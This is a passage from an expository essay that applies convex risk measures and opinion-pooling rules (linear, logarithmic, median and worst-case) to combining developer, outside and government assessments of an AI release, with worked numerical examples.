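Here α is the *penalty function*, which assigns a number to each probability model. An evaluator calculates the expected loss under every conceivable model, subtracts that model's penalty, and takes the highest result as the risk figure. Models with small penalties strongly influence the figure, and an infinite penalty excludes a model. Föllmer and Weber describe the models as plausible ones that the evaluator takes "more or less seriously", and Föllmer and Knispel compare them to stress tests.

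Any such formula gives a convex risk measure, because the expected loss under a single Q minus a fixed number satisfies all three axioms, and taking the maximum over many models preserves them. The axioms don't mention probabilities, but a geometric argument shows that every convex risk measure can be written this way. Each plan in the worked case is a point in space whose three coordinates are its losses in the three states. The accepted plans form a convex set, so a plane can separate them from any refused plan. The plane is given by three coefficients, one for each state. None of them can be negative, because lowering a loss never turns an accepted plan into a refused one. After rescaling, they add up to one, which makes them probabilities.

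Each such plane therefore amounts to a probability model with a cap on expected loss, and the evaluator accepts any plan that stays within all the caps. If the allowance is zero, as finance texts usually assume, the cap for Q is its penalty α(Q), the highest expected loss under Q among all accepted plans.

For the entropic measure, the penalty is the tolerance multiplied by the *relative entropy* of Q, a measure of how far Q departs from the evaluator's own model P. It is the sum, over all states, of Q × ln(Q/P). With a tolerance of 1,000, D's figure of 1.8 arises like this:

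| Model Q | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's own | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| The model that gives the maximum | 0.27% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| G's | 0.5% | 5.95 | 137.1 | −131.1 |
| E's | 1% | 10.5 | 55.7 | −45.2 |

D's caution has the same effect as nearly tripling its probability of a catastrophe and then subtracting 1. E's and G's models don't affect the result because their penalties are much larger than their expected losses. G's model has the higher penalty, even though G is less worried about a catastrophe, because G disagrees so strongly with D about serious incidents.

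A coherent measure can always be written with a penalty function that takes only the values zero and infinity. The evaluator considers a set of models at full weight, ignores the rest, and adopts the worst expected loss in the set. Decision theorists study this rule as "multiple priors". For expected shortfall over the worst 1%, the set contains every model that makes no state more than 100 times as probable as the evaluator thinks it is. D's set therefore includes a model with a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 90% chance of a serious incident, which has an expected loss of 109. It also includes E's and G's models, so by using expected shortfall D has, in a sense, already allowed for their views.

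But the formula doesn't show what an evaluator believes. A figure of 109 could be D's expected shortfall, with a 0.1% probability of a catastrophe, or the expected loss of an evaluator who puts that probability at almost 11%. More evidence could change the second evaluator's estimate, whereas D's figure is high largely because D chose a cautious measure. Anyone combining several assessments should therefore ask each evaluator for its probabilities and its risk measure separately.

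### Is a smaller release a mixture?

Convexity can be applied to a half-scale release, as a mixture of a full release and no release, if halving the scale halves the loss in every state. This is plausible for harms that occur user by user, such as routine fraud. Under E's entropic measure with a tolerance of 200, the full release has a figure of 181 and no release has a figure of 0, for an average of about 91. If every loss halves, the half-scale release has a figure of only 21.

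A catastrophe may need only one malicious user, though, so halving the number of users might halve the chance of each harm without making any harm smaller. E's probability of a catastrophe would fall to 0.5%, but the loss would still be 1,000. The figure would then be 111, which is lower than 181, as expected from monotonicity, but higher than the average of 91.

This doesn't contradict the axiom, which applies to averaging two losses state by state. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, distinguish such averaging from choosing between two plans at random, which adds a risk of its own. The half-scale release with halved probabilities has the same distribution of losses as a coin toss between full release and no release. They prove that, under some technical conditions, expected loss is the only convex measure based on the distribution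 of losses for which the risk of a random choice between two plans never exceeds the average of the plans' risks.

The same problem arises with models A and B. If a failure costs 1,000 regardless of how many customers use the model, offering both gives a 1.6% chance of losing 1,000. This raises the expected shortfall from 800 to 1,000, so the company would do better to offer only one.

A staged release is not a mixture either, because its later losses depend on what the developer learns and does. Suppose the developer starts with a tenth of the users and stops at the first sign of trouble. If a serious incident would appear at that stage but a catastrophe would appear only once everybody has access, the loss from the incident falls from 10 to 1, while the loss from the catastrophe stays at 1,000. D's expected loss then falls only from 1.1 to 1.01. If the first stage also revealed the catastrophe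 and limited its loss to 100, the expected loss would be 0.11. So an evaluator needs to ask what a small release would reveal and whether the developer would really stop. Once the evaluator has used the answers to set the losses in each state, monotonicity is enough to compare the staged plan with a full release, without convexity.

### Can a gain make up for a catastrophe?

The translation axiom also applies to gains. If the release brought a sure benefit of 6, E's expected loss would fall from 10.5 to 4.5, and E would accept the plan with an allowance of 5, even though a catastrophe would still cause a loss of 994. This is reasonable for a bank, because an extra million in capital can pay a million in debts, but an AI company's profits do little for the victims of a catastrophe.

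Finance has a similar problem. Gao and Munari (2017), in *Surplus-invariant risk measures*, study tests that count losses but ignore the size of any gain. They argue that regulators need such a test when one group enjoys the gains and another bears the losses. The shareholders of a company with limited liability, for example, keep its profits but don't have to cover its debts if it fails. Artzner and colleagues included this property, *surplus invariance*, in a 1996 draft, but later replaced it with the translation axiom because a measure can't have both.

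Gains can also offset a catastrophe in expected shortfall. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 and otherwise brings a gain of 110. The catastrophe accounts for a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes and the gain for the rest, so the expected shortfall at that level is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 110 = 1. Without the gain, it would be 100.

One remedy is to count every gain as zero before computing the risk figure. The translation axiom then fails for gains but still holds for sure losses added to a plan that has no gains. The worked case already does this by leaving benefits out of the losses. Keeping both surplus invariance and coherence leads to a much harsher rule. Gao and Munari cite a proof that an acceptance set with both properties must essentially consist of the plans that cause no loss in chosen scenarios. If catastrophe is one of those scenarios, even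 D would have to refuse, however small its probability estimate.

Leaving out gains isn't always right. Gao and Munari themselves consider surplus invariance inappropriate when a test is meant to weigh risks against returns. An AI model that speeds up medical research may help the public it endangers, and a model that helps defenders repair software may prevent some of the harm it would otherwise cause. It seems reasonable to subtract prevented harm from the loss in the relevant state, to consider other public benefits when setting the allowance, and to leave the company's profits out of both.

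### Do harms scale with use?

Doubling the number of users need not double the harm. One leaked recipe for a weapon may be as bad as a thousand copies, while a fault in a model that runs half the world's software might do much more than twice the damage of a fault in one that runs a quarter. An evaluator can account for both cases in the losses they enter. The scaling axiom applies to losses rather than users, and requires the risk figure to double if every loss doubles.

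The axiom that doubling every loss doubles the risk is obviously right if the losses double only because the unit has changed. It is much less obvious when the harm itself doubles and may become too large to recover from. Expected shortfall obeys the axiom, so D's figure doubles from 109 to 218. D's entropic figure, with the tolerance still at 1,000, more than triples, from 1.8 to 6.6.

Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, keep monotonicity and translation but replace both scaling and convexity with one weaker condition. A measure is *star-shaped* if

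ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for every λ greater than 1

Under a star-shaped risk measure, the risk per unit of exposure never falls as the exposure grows. For D's entropic measure with a tolerance of 1,000, the risk per unit is 1.4 at half scale, 1.8 at full scale and 3.3 at double scale. An accepted plan also stays acceptable if all its losses shrink by the same proportion. All convex measures that assign 0 to "no release" are star-shaped, and so is value-at-risk.

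Artzner and colleagues used this inequality to argue for scaling, since a large position may be disproportionately hard to sell. But subadditivity requires the opposite inequality, that carrying out a plan twice has at most twice the risk figure of carrying it out once. Together, the two inequalities make the risk figure exactly proportional to size. Castagnoli and colleagues object that subadditivity thereby removes the concentration effect that the first inequality was meant to capture.

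One reason they give for abandoning convexity is that a decision-maker may be able to reduce a risk by choosing among precautions. Suppose a developer can afford a safeguard against hacking or one against biological weapons, but not both. Each danger has a 1% probability without its safeguard and zero probability with it. Plan X would lose 1,000 if the hacking danger occurred, and plan Y would lose 1,000 if the biological one occurred. With the right safeguard, either plan has an expected loss of 0. A mixture of half of X and half of Y is exposed to both dangers, so whichever safeguard the developer chooses, an expected loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 remains. The mixture is riskier than either plan, so a measure that takes the choice of safeguard into account should not be convex.

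In this example the developer uses the lower of two convex risk figures, one for each safeguard. Castagnoli and colleagues prove that every star-shaped measure is the minimum of some collection of convex measures. A developer who is free to choose its evaluator and picks the most lenient one is also taking a minimum. In the worked case, with all three using expected loss, this gives D's figure of 1.1. Taking the minimum is reasonable for safeguards because choosing a better one makes harm less likely. Choosing a more lenient evaluator does not, so a rule for combining judgments can be star-shaped and still be bad.

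## Averaging evaluators, and why medians behave differently

Averaging gives every evaluator some influence, whereas a developer that adopts the lowest risk figure ignores all but one. The developer can average the evaluators' probabilities and compute one risk figure from the result, or average the risk figures the evaluators computed themselves.

### Two ways to average probabilities

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the evaluators' probabilities. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) trace the idea to Laplace in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*. In the worked case, with a weight of one third for each evaluator, the pooled probability of a catastrophe is (0.1% + 1% + 0.5%) / 3 = 0.533%.

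The *logarithmic pool* is the weighted geometric average of the evaluators' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 100%. With three equally weighted evaluators, we multiply their probabilities for each state and take the cube root. This gives 0.368% for a catastrophe, 3.62% for a serious incident and 94.23% for no harm. These add up to only 98.22%, so we divide each by 0.9822.

| Pool | No harm | Serious incident | Catastrophe | Expected loss |
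|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94.3% | 5.17% | 0.533% | 5.85 |
| Logarithmic | 95.9% | 3.69% | 0.375% | 4.12 |

With an allowance of 5, a panel that uses the linear pool refuses the release and a panel that uses the logarithmic pool accepts it. Both panels have the same three opinions and weight them equally. (How to choose the weights is a separate problem.)

The logarithmic pool is lower here because it takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small probabilities a strong effect. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%.

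This can be an advantage. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a monster under one of three beds. One expert all but rules out the first bed, another all but rules out the second, and each considers the other two beds equally likely. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which better reflects that the experts have between them all but ruled out the first two. The same work reports that the logarithmic pool usually does better than the linear one on real data. But such comparisons need many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has those for AI catastrophes.

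The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to low probabilities is a disadvantage if the low probability is careless or self-serving. Suppose the developer (D) lowers its probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to one in a million. The expected loss under the logarithmic pool then falls from 4.12 to 0.75, which is below the 1.1 implied by D's original probability. Under the linear pool it falls only from 5.85 to 5.52. If D reports exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives a catastrophe zero probability, whatever the others report. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines the logarithmic pool only for people who give every state a positive probability.

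### Pooling one event at a time

The linear pool's probability for an event depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event. A panel concerned only with catastrophes can average the three evaluators' probabilities of catastrophe without asking about serious incidents. Dietrich and List point out that this property also prevents anyone from changing the result for one event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them.

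The logarithmic pool lacks this property, because the rescaling depends on all the states. If the panel merges "no harm" and "serious incident" into "no catastrophe" before pooling, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 0.375% to 0.369%.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose two evaluators both think that a release has a 10% chance of causing harm. One assigns 9% to a hacking disaster and 1% to a biological one, and the other reverses these numbers. If either disaster counts as a loss of 100, both evaluators have an expected loss of 10, so both refuse the release under an allowance of 8. The geometric average is 3% for each disaster and 90% for no harm. After rescaling, each disaster has a probability of 3.125%, so the expected loss is 6.25 and the panel would accept a release that both its members refuse. If the panel had asked only about "harm" and "no harm", the logarithmic pool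 would have given a 10% probability of harm and the panel would have refused.

The linear pool can't produce this result as long as the evaluators agree on the losses, because its expected loss is the average of theirs. If every evaluator's expected loss exceeds the allowance, so does the average. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) cites a theorem by Philippe Mongin that makes this an argument for the linear pool in particular. The theorem shows that any other rule that produces a single probability model will, in some cases, favour one option when every evaluator expects the other to be better.

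The linear pool is also the only rule that computes each event's pooled probability solely from the evaluators' probabilities for that event and matches any probability model they all share. Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved this for three or more states. The proof for three states goes roughly as follows. If all the evaluators give a state zero probability, the pool must do so too. The pooled probability of that state doesn't depend on whether they agree about the other states, and if they did agree, the pool would have to match their shared model, which gives the state zero.

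Now suppose everybody gives state 2 a probability of zero. States 1 and 3 then make up the full 100%, so the function for state 3 determines the function for state 1. If everybody gives state 1 zero instead, the function for state 3 determines the one for state 2 in exactly the same way. States 1 and 2 therefore have the same function, and by the same reasoning so does state 3. Call it F, and let *x* and *y* be the lists of the evaluators' probabilities for states 1 and 2. If every evaluator moves all the probability of state 2 to state 1, nothing changes for state 3, so the pooled total for the first two states must also stay the same:

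F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y)

A function that has this property and is never negative must be a weighted sum. The weights add up to one because the pool equals the evaluators' model whenever they all share the same one.

The proof also shows that the weights must be the same for every event. A panel can't give a biosecurity laboratory more weight on biological weapons and a team of hackers more weight on cyberattacks, because the pooled probabilities might then not add up. Looking at each event separately can also waste information. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), somebody who consults two professors also asks them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If either professor gives this a positive probability, he will stop trusting that professor on the questions he cares about. A rule with fixed weights that considers each question by itself can't use such a clue.

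### Evidence before or after pooling

The main argument for the logarithmic pool is a property called *external Bayesianity*. When all the evaluators receive the same new evidence, updating first and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose the three evaluators learn that the release would certainly cause some harm, but not which kind. Each rules out the no-harm state and rescales the probabilities of the other two. The probability of a catastrophe rises to 9.1% for D, 16.7% for the outside evaluator (E) and 5% for the government institute (G). The linear pool of these new probabilities is 10.3%, with an expected loss of 111.5. Pooling first and then updating would have given 9.4% and 102.6. The logarithmic pool gives 9.2% and 101.4 in either order.

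To see why, let L be the probability of the evidence in a given state. Each evaluator updates by multiplying the probability of that state by L and then rescaling. The logarithmic pool with equal weights takes the cube root of each of the three results and multiplies them, so L enters as

L^(1/3) × L^(1/3) × L^(1/3) = L

One would update the pool itself by this same factor. The argument works for any weights that add up to one. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a partial converse. If the pooled probability of a state depends, apart from the rescaling, only on the state and the evaluators' probabilities for it, then only logarithmic pools with such weights have the property. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions in such results too technical to be convincing in themselves.

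They argue that without this property, someone who holds evidence can influence the pooled opinion by choosing when to disclose it. Developers are often in that position because they see most test results first.

The linear pool has the property only in special cases. For two people, Elkin and Pettigrew give Albert Madansky's theorem that one of them must have all the weight, or they must agree on how likely the evidence was or on what follows from it. But Elkin and Pettigrew aren't sure that this is a defect. Howard Raiffa showed that updating the linear pool is equivalent to averaging the updated opinions with new weights. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to the evidence. In the example, D had given "some harm" a probability of 1.1%, E had given it 6% and G 10%, so their weights change from a third each to 6.4%, 35.1% and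 58.5%. It seems reasonable that D, who was the most surprised, should lose influence.

Crès and colleagues offer an interpretation that fits this well. Suppose exactly one evaluator has the right probability model, and the weights on D, E and G are the probabilities that each is that evaluator. The linear pool is then the decision-maker's own probability, and the mistake would be to keep the weights fixed when evidence favours one of the models.

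The same interpretation explains why the linear pool can link failures that every evaluator considers independent, which critics hold against it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail. D thinks each has a 10% chance of failing, E thinks 50%, and both believe the failures are independent. The probability that both fail is then 1% for D and 25% for E. Under the linear pool, each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 13%, rather than the 9% that independence would imply. If one evaluator is right and nobody knows which, this link is correct, because the failure of the first safeguard is evidence that E is right, which makes the second more likely to fail.

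With the logarithmic pool, each safeguard has a 25% chance of failing and there is a 6.25% chance that both fail, so the failures remain independent. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists this property as "factorization preservation". It holds for separate facts like these, but not for every pair of events that the evaluators consider independent.

Elkin and Pettigrew think a group should care about independence because it could otherwise lose money. In their example, Bill and Sue pool their probabilities for a coin toss and for rain, and they lose $52.50 to a bookmaker whatever happens. But they lose because they price two of the four bets with the linear pool and the other two as if the coin and the rain were still independent. If they had used the pool for all four, the bookmaker would have had no sure profit.

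No formula except copying one evaluator can both pool each event separately and be externally Bayesian. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) mentions this result along with an objection from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, who argue that a pool is not any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That may be true of a summary of expert opinion, but a panel that makes a series of deployment decisions acts as a single decision-maker, and contradictions between its decisions have consequences.

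Both pools can also be badly wrong when the evaluators have different evidence. In the earlier example, two evaluators started at 1%, ran independent tests and each arrived at 9.2%, although their joint evidence supports just over 50%. Both pools give 9.2%, because they return any probability that all the evaluators share. For this situation, Dietrich and List recommend a *multiplicative pool*. With two evaluators, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, dividing by their shared prior, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, this gives 0.0917² / 0.01 = 0.842 for a dangerous AI and 0.9083² / 0.99 = 0.833 for a harmless one, so the pooled probability of danger is 50.3%.

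The multiplicative pool requires the panel to know the prior and the evidence to be independent. Elkin and Pettigrew add that if people have to report their probabilities in such detail, asking them for the evidence would be easier. Real evaluators usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. METR, for example, relied partly on Anthropic's evidence and partly on its own tests. Dietrich and List consider neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool justified in such cases.

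### Averaging before or after measuring risk

If the evaluators use expected loss, the panel gets 5.85 whether it calculates the loss from the linear pool of their probabilities or averages their individual expected losses. With more cautious risk measures, the two methods can give very different results.

In D's model, catastrophes make up a fifth of the worst 0.5% of cases and serious incidents the rest, so the expected shortfall over those cases is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208. In E's and G's models, catastrophes make up all of the worst 0.5%, so the expected shortfall is 1,000 in both. The average of the three figures is 736. But the linear pool gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.533%, so catastrophes also make up all of its worst 0.5%, and its expected shortfall is 1,000.

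Pooling the evaluators' models before computing expected shortfall never gives a lower figure than averaging their separate figures. Imagine 3,000 possible outcomes, 1,000 from each of the three models. Averaging the separate figures uses the worst five outcomes from each model. Pooling first uses the worst fifteen of all 3,000, which are together at least as bad as the fifteen used in averaging. E's model contains ten catastrophes, but only five count when E's figure is computed separately. After pooling, the other five can replace the serious incidents among D's worst five.

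*A theory for combinations of risk measures* (Righi, 2018) provides the tools for a formal proof. An evaluator's expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% is the highest expected loss under any model that makes no state more than 200 times as probable as the evaluator thinks it is. The average of the evaluators' worst such models has an expected loss of 736 and makes no state more than 200 times as probable as the linear pool does. The pool's expected shortfall therefore can't be lower than 736.

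For the worst 1%, however, the evaluators' figures of 109, 1,000 and 505 average 538, the same as the linear pool's figure. E's ten catastrophes now exactly fill E's worst 1%, so none are left over.

The entropic risk measure behaves similarly. With a tolerance of 200, the three figures average 106.7, but the linear pool gives 116.3, so with an allowance of 110 the decision would depend on whether we average before or after applying the measure. The measure takes the logarithm of an average, which is at least as high as the average of the logarithms because the logarithm curves downwards.

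The linear pool's value-at-risk can instead be lower than the average of the evaluators' values-at-risk. Suppose one evaluator gives a catastrophe a 1.5% probability, two others give it 0.1%, and no lesser harm is possible. At the 1% level, the first evaluator's value-at-risk is 1,000 and the others' is 0, so the average is 333. The linear pool gives a catastrophe a probability of less than 0.6%, so its value-at-risk is 0.

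Neither order is always right. A panel that pools first treats the disagreement as part of the risk and applies its caution to the combined risk. A panel that averages figures lets each evaluator be cautious within its own model but is risk-neutral about which evaluator is right. In practice, averaging figures also lets evaluators with different risk measures take part, but the average is hard to interpret if one reports an expected loss and another an expected shortfall.

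### Which combinations stay convex

Righi proves that if every evaluator uses a convex risk measure, the panel's combined measure is also convex when the rule for combining their figures has the same three properties that define a convex measure. The combined figure must never fall when one evaluator's figure rises, and it must rise by *m* when all of them rise by *m*. The combined figure for the average of two lists of figures must also be no higher than the average of the two lists' combined figures.

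The proof considers a mixture of two plans. Each evaluator's figure for the mixture is at most the average of that evaluator's figures for the two plans. Replacing the mixture's figures with these averages cannot lower the combined result. By the third property, the result after this replacement is at most the average of the combined figures for the two plans.

Weighted averages have all three properties, and so does the maximum. Righi also derives the penalty function of an average. The penalty for a model Q is the lowest average of the evaluators' penalties across all the ways to write Q as a weighted average of one model per evaluator. If all the measures are coherent, the combined measure is the worst expected loss over all weighted averages of one model from each evaluator's set. Crès and colleagues prove the same equivalence for decision-makers who judge each option by the worst model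 in a set. A panel can therefore average the final figures without seeing the sets behind them.

The median lacks the third property. Suppose three evaluators are each certain of a different state and all use expected loss. Plan X causes a loss of 10 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and plan Y causes a loss of 10 in state 2 and nothing otherwise.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
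| Evaluator certain of state 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Evaluator certain of state 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Evaluator certain of state 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With an allowance of 4, a panel that uses the median would accept X for all customers or Y for all customers, but not X for half of them and Y for the other half. Only one evaluator expects harm from each plan alone, and the size of that harm doesn't affect the median. The mixture does less harm in the worst state, but two evaluators expect some harm from it, which raises the median above 4.

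This is more worrying when a developer wants to carry out both plans in full. The losses are then 10, 10 and 0, so the median is 10. If the developer submitted the plans one after the other, both would be approved with a median of 0, and the panel could not work out the combined median from those two figures. The average for both plans together is 6.7, which is the sum of their separate averages.

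The minimum can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example of the two safeguards. Even when it produces a convex measure, it can be a bad rule. In an example from Crès and colleagues, one expert believes only that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another believes only the reverse. Both cautiously calculate expected loss from the worst probabilities compatible with their beliefs. For a loss of 10 in state 1, the first expert's figure is 10 and the second's is 5. For a loss of 10 in state 2, the first expert's figure is 5 and the second's is 10. Taking the lower figure gives 5 both times, the same result as being sure that the two states are equally likely. Neither expert is sure of that, and Crès and colleagues find such confidence poorly justified.

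The median still has an advantage. Castagnoli and colleagues describe a board of experts who each propose a convex risk measure, and point out that an average is sensitive to outliers. If E's expected loss rose from 10.5 to 500, the average in the worked case would jump from 5.85 to 169, while the median would stay at 5.95. The median's stability is useful if E has made a mistake, but dangerous if E alone has found a real problem. When a panel compares the median of three figures with an allowance, it is in effect taking a majority vote.

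Castagnoli and colleagues also prove that the median of convex measures is at least star-shaped, so scaling down an accepted plan can't make it unacceptable. They discuss a similar compromise for the European Central Bank (ECB), which buys bonds through national central banks that may each measure risk differently. Holding enough capital to satisfy the most cautious bank would tie up a lot of money, and relying on the least cautious one would be fragile. The ECB could instead take a weighted average of the highest and lowest figures, giving the highest more weight if it wants to be more cautious. With equal weights, this gives (10.5 + 1.1) / 2 = 5.8 in the worked case. This rule is also star-shaped, but including the minimum means it is generally not convex.

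A panel that wants to ignore one outlier and keep convexity can average the two highest figures. In the worked case, this gives (10.5 + 5.95) / 2 = 8.2. More generally, a rule that weights figures by their rank preserves convexity if a higher figure never gets less weight than a lower one. Such a rule protects the panel from an evaluator who reports far too little risk, but not from one who reports far too much.

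### Risk measures as pools of opinions

The average, the median, the minimum and the maximum are special cases of one formula. Amarante and Ghossoub (2021), in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures*, study generalised averages that they call *non-linear pools*. In an ordinary average, each evaluator has a weight, and a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. A non-linear pool instead uses a *capacity*, which gives every group its own weight between 0 and 1. A group never weighs less than a smaller group within it, but its weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights.

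To compute the pool, one starts with the lowest figure, which every evaluator reaches, and climbs from one figure to the next. Each step counts in proportion to the weight of the group whose figures reach at least that high. In the worked case, all three evaluators reach 1.1, E and G both reach 5.95, and only E reaches 10.5:

combined figure = 1.1 + 4.85 × weight of E and G together + 4.55 × weight of E alone

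| Rule | Weight of E alone | Weight of E and G together | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5.85 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 5.95 |
| Average of the two highest | 1/2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 10.5 |

Under the median, two evaluators who have no influence separately determine the result together. The mixture of X and Y therefore had a higher median risk than either plan, because it combined two objections that hadn't affected the median on their own.

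Amarante and Ghossoub prove that one axiom and a mild technical condition characterise these pools. They also show that many risk measures, including value-at-risk and every coherent measure, are themselves non-linear pools of opinions. To write D's value-at-risk at the 1% level as a pool, we can assign each state an expert who is certain that it will occur. A group of these experts has a weight of 1 if D gives their states a total probability of more than 1%, and 0 otherwise. A serious incident and a catastrophe together have a probability of 1.1%, so the step from 0 to 10 counts in full. A catastrophe alone has a probability of only 0.1%, so the step from 10 to 1,000 doesn't count, and the result is 10.

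If each of the three evaluators has a one-third chance of being right, the median of their figures is the value-at-risk at the 50% level, applied to the uncertainty about who is right. The average of the two highest figures is the expected shortfall over the worst two thirds of cases. So the median, like value-at-risk, violates convexity because it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its cut-off are.

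Amarante and Ghossoub discuss only briefly whether their approach extends to all convex measures. Righi gives a general formula for combining rules with the three properties above, under a technical continuity condition that always holds for a finite panel. Every such rule is equivalent to computing the evaluators' weighted average under every possible weighting, subtracting a penalty set for each weighting, and taking the highest result. The ordinary average gives every weighting but one an infinite penalty. If no weighting is penalized, the highest result comes from putting all the weight on the evaluator with the highest figure.

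## Deciding by the worst case among evaluators

The worst-case rule puts all the weight on the evaluator with the highest figure. In the worked case, where everyone uses expected loss, the combined figure is the outside evaluator's (E's) 10.5. This exceeds both an allowance of 5 and one of 8, so E alone can block the release in either case. With a shared allowance, the rule effectively gives every evaluator a veto.

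The evaluator whose expected loss is used can change from plan to plan. Suppose a new safeguard prevents all the harm from a catastrophe but not from a serious incident, so the losses are 0, 10 and 0. The expected losses are 0.1 for the developer (D), 0.5 for E and 0.95 for the government institute (G), so G's figure, the highest, becomes the combined one.

### Choosing with several priors

The worst-case rule has the same form as a rule that decision theorists have derived from axioms about choice, so using it need not be mere timidity. They started from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each contain 100 balls, each either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the proportions in urn B. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

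Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability model explains this. If you would rather bet on black from A than from B, you must think black has less than a 50% chance in B. By the same reasoning, you must also think red has less than a 50% chance in B, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by the least favourable one. If the share of black balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour from urn B has a minimum expected gain of $40, while a bet on urn A has an expected gain of $50. The *maxmin* rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected gain or, when outcomes are measured as losses, the lowest maximum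 expected loss.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a decision-maker follows this rule exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the decision-maker can rank all plans without cycles, very small changes in a mixture don't reverse a clear preference, and a plan that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two axioms are about mixtures, in which a lottery decides, within each state, which of two plans' outcomes occurs.

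*Uncertainty aversion* means that if someone is indifferent between two plans, they consider a mixture of the two at least as good as either. Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007), in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, give the example of two bets that pay 1,000 in opposite states. An equal mixture has a 50% chance of paying 1,000 whichever state occurs, so the probabilities of the states no longer matter.

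*Certainty-independence* means that a preference between two plans stays the same if we mix both, in the same proportion, with a plan that has the same outcome in every state. Classical expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any plan, which rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose plan X loses 10 in state 1, plan Y loses 10 in state 2, and the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 40% and 55%. The highest expected loss is 5.5 for X and 6 for Y, so the panel prefers X. If we then mix each plan half-and-half with X, the preference reverses. Mixing X with itself gives X, whose highest expected loss is still 5.5, while mixing Y with X gives an expected loss of 5 in either state. This happens because X and Y offset each other, which a plan with the same outcome in every state can't do.

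The axioms assume a scale for losses on which an even chance of losing 0 or 10 is as bad as a sure loss of 5. Someone who thinks a catastrophe twice as large is more than twice as bad must therefore assign it a loss more than twice as large. With losses measured on this scale, the maxmin rule is a coherent risk measure.

### Variational preferences

*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) obtains a wider class of rules by weakening certainty-independence. Under the weaker axiom, someone who prefers one plan to another when both are mixed half-and-half with a guaranteed outcome must keep that preference if the guaranteed outcome changes, but may change their mind if the proportions change. Preferences that satisfy this axiom and the other four are called *variational*. Converted from utilities to losses,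 they have the same form as a convex risk measure, which subtracts each probability model's penalty from the expected loss under that model and takes the highest result. Föllmer and colleagues show that the weaker version of certainty-independence leads to the translation axiom and uncertainty aversion leads to convexity, while the full version adds scaling.

D's entropic measure with a tolerance of 1,000 satisfies only the weaker version. The release has a figure of 1.8, so D would prefer a sure loss of 1.6 to it. Mixing each option half-and-half with "no release" halves its losses. The release's figure is then 0.7 and the sure loss is 0.8, so D would prefer the release.

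*Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue, 2012) describes variational preferences as the special case in which aversion to uncertainty doesn't change with wealth. The paper's more general preferences let people accept more uncertainty as they grow richer. Such preferences may suit an investor better than a panel judging a risk to the public.

Choices like those in Ellsberg's experiment are common, but whether they are rational is debatable. Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, describes a failure to account for them as rational responses to ambiguity. But a panel has a reason for caution that a single person betting on an urn does not have. Crès and colleagues mention the argument that if people's beliefs differ, it may not be rational to insist on one of them.

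### A set of weights instead of one

The worst-case rule ignores how many evaluators hold each view. In an example from Crès and colleagues, nine experts give an event a probability of 40% and one gives it 10%. If the event is harmful, the worst case is 40%, and it would still be 40% if nine experts had said 10% and only one had said 40%.

In a proposed compromise between the worst-case rule and an ordinary average, the decision-maker averages the evaluators' assessments under each of a limited set of weightings and adopts the worst result.

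Suppose the panel in the worked case allows each evaluator a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The highest average gives E as much weight as possible and D as little as possible, which leaves 0.3 for G:

0.5 × 10.5 + 0.3 × 5.95 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 7.255

The panel refuses the release at an allowance of 5 and accepts it at 8, where E can no longer block it alone. Raising E's maximum weight wouldn't change this as long as D and G each keep at least 0.2, because E could then have at most 0.6, which gives a figure of 7.71, still below 8.

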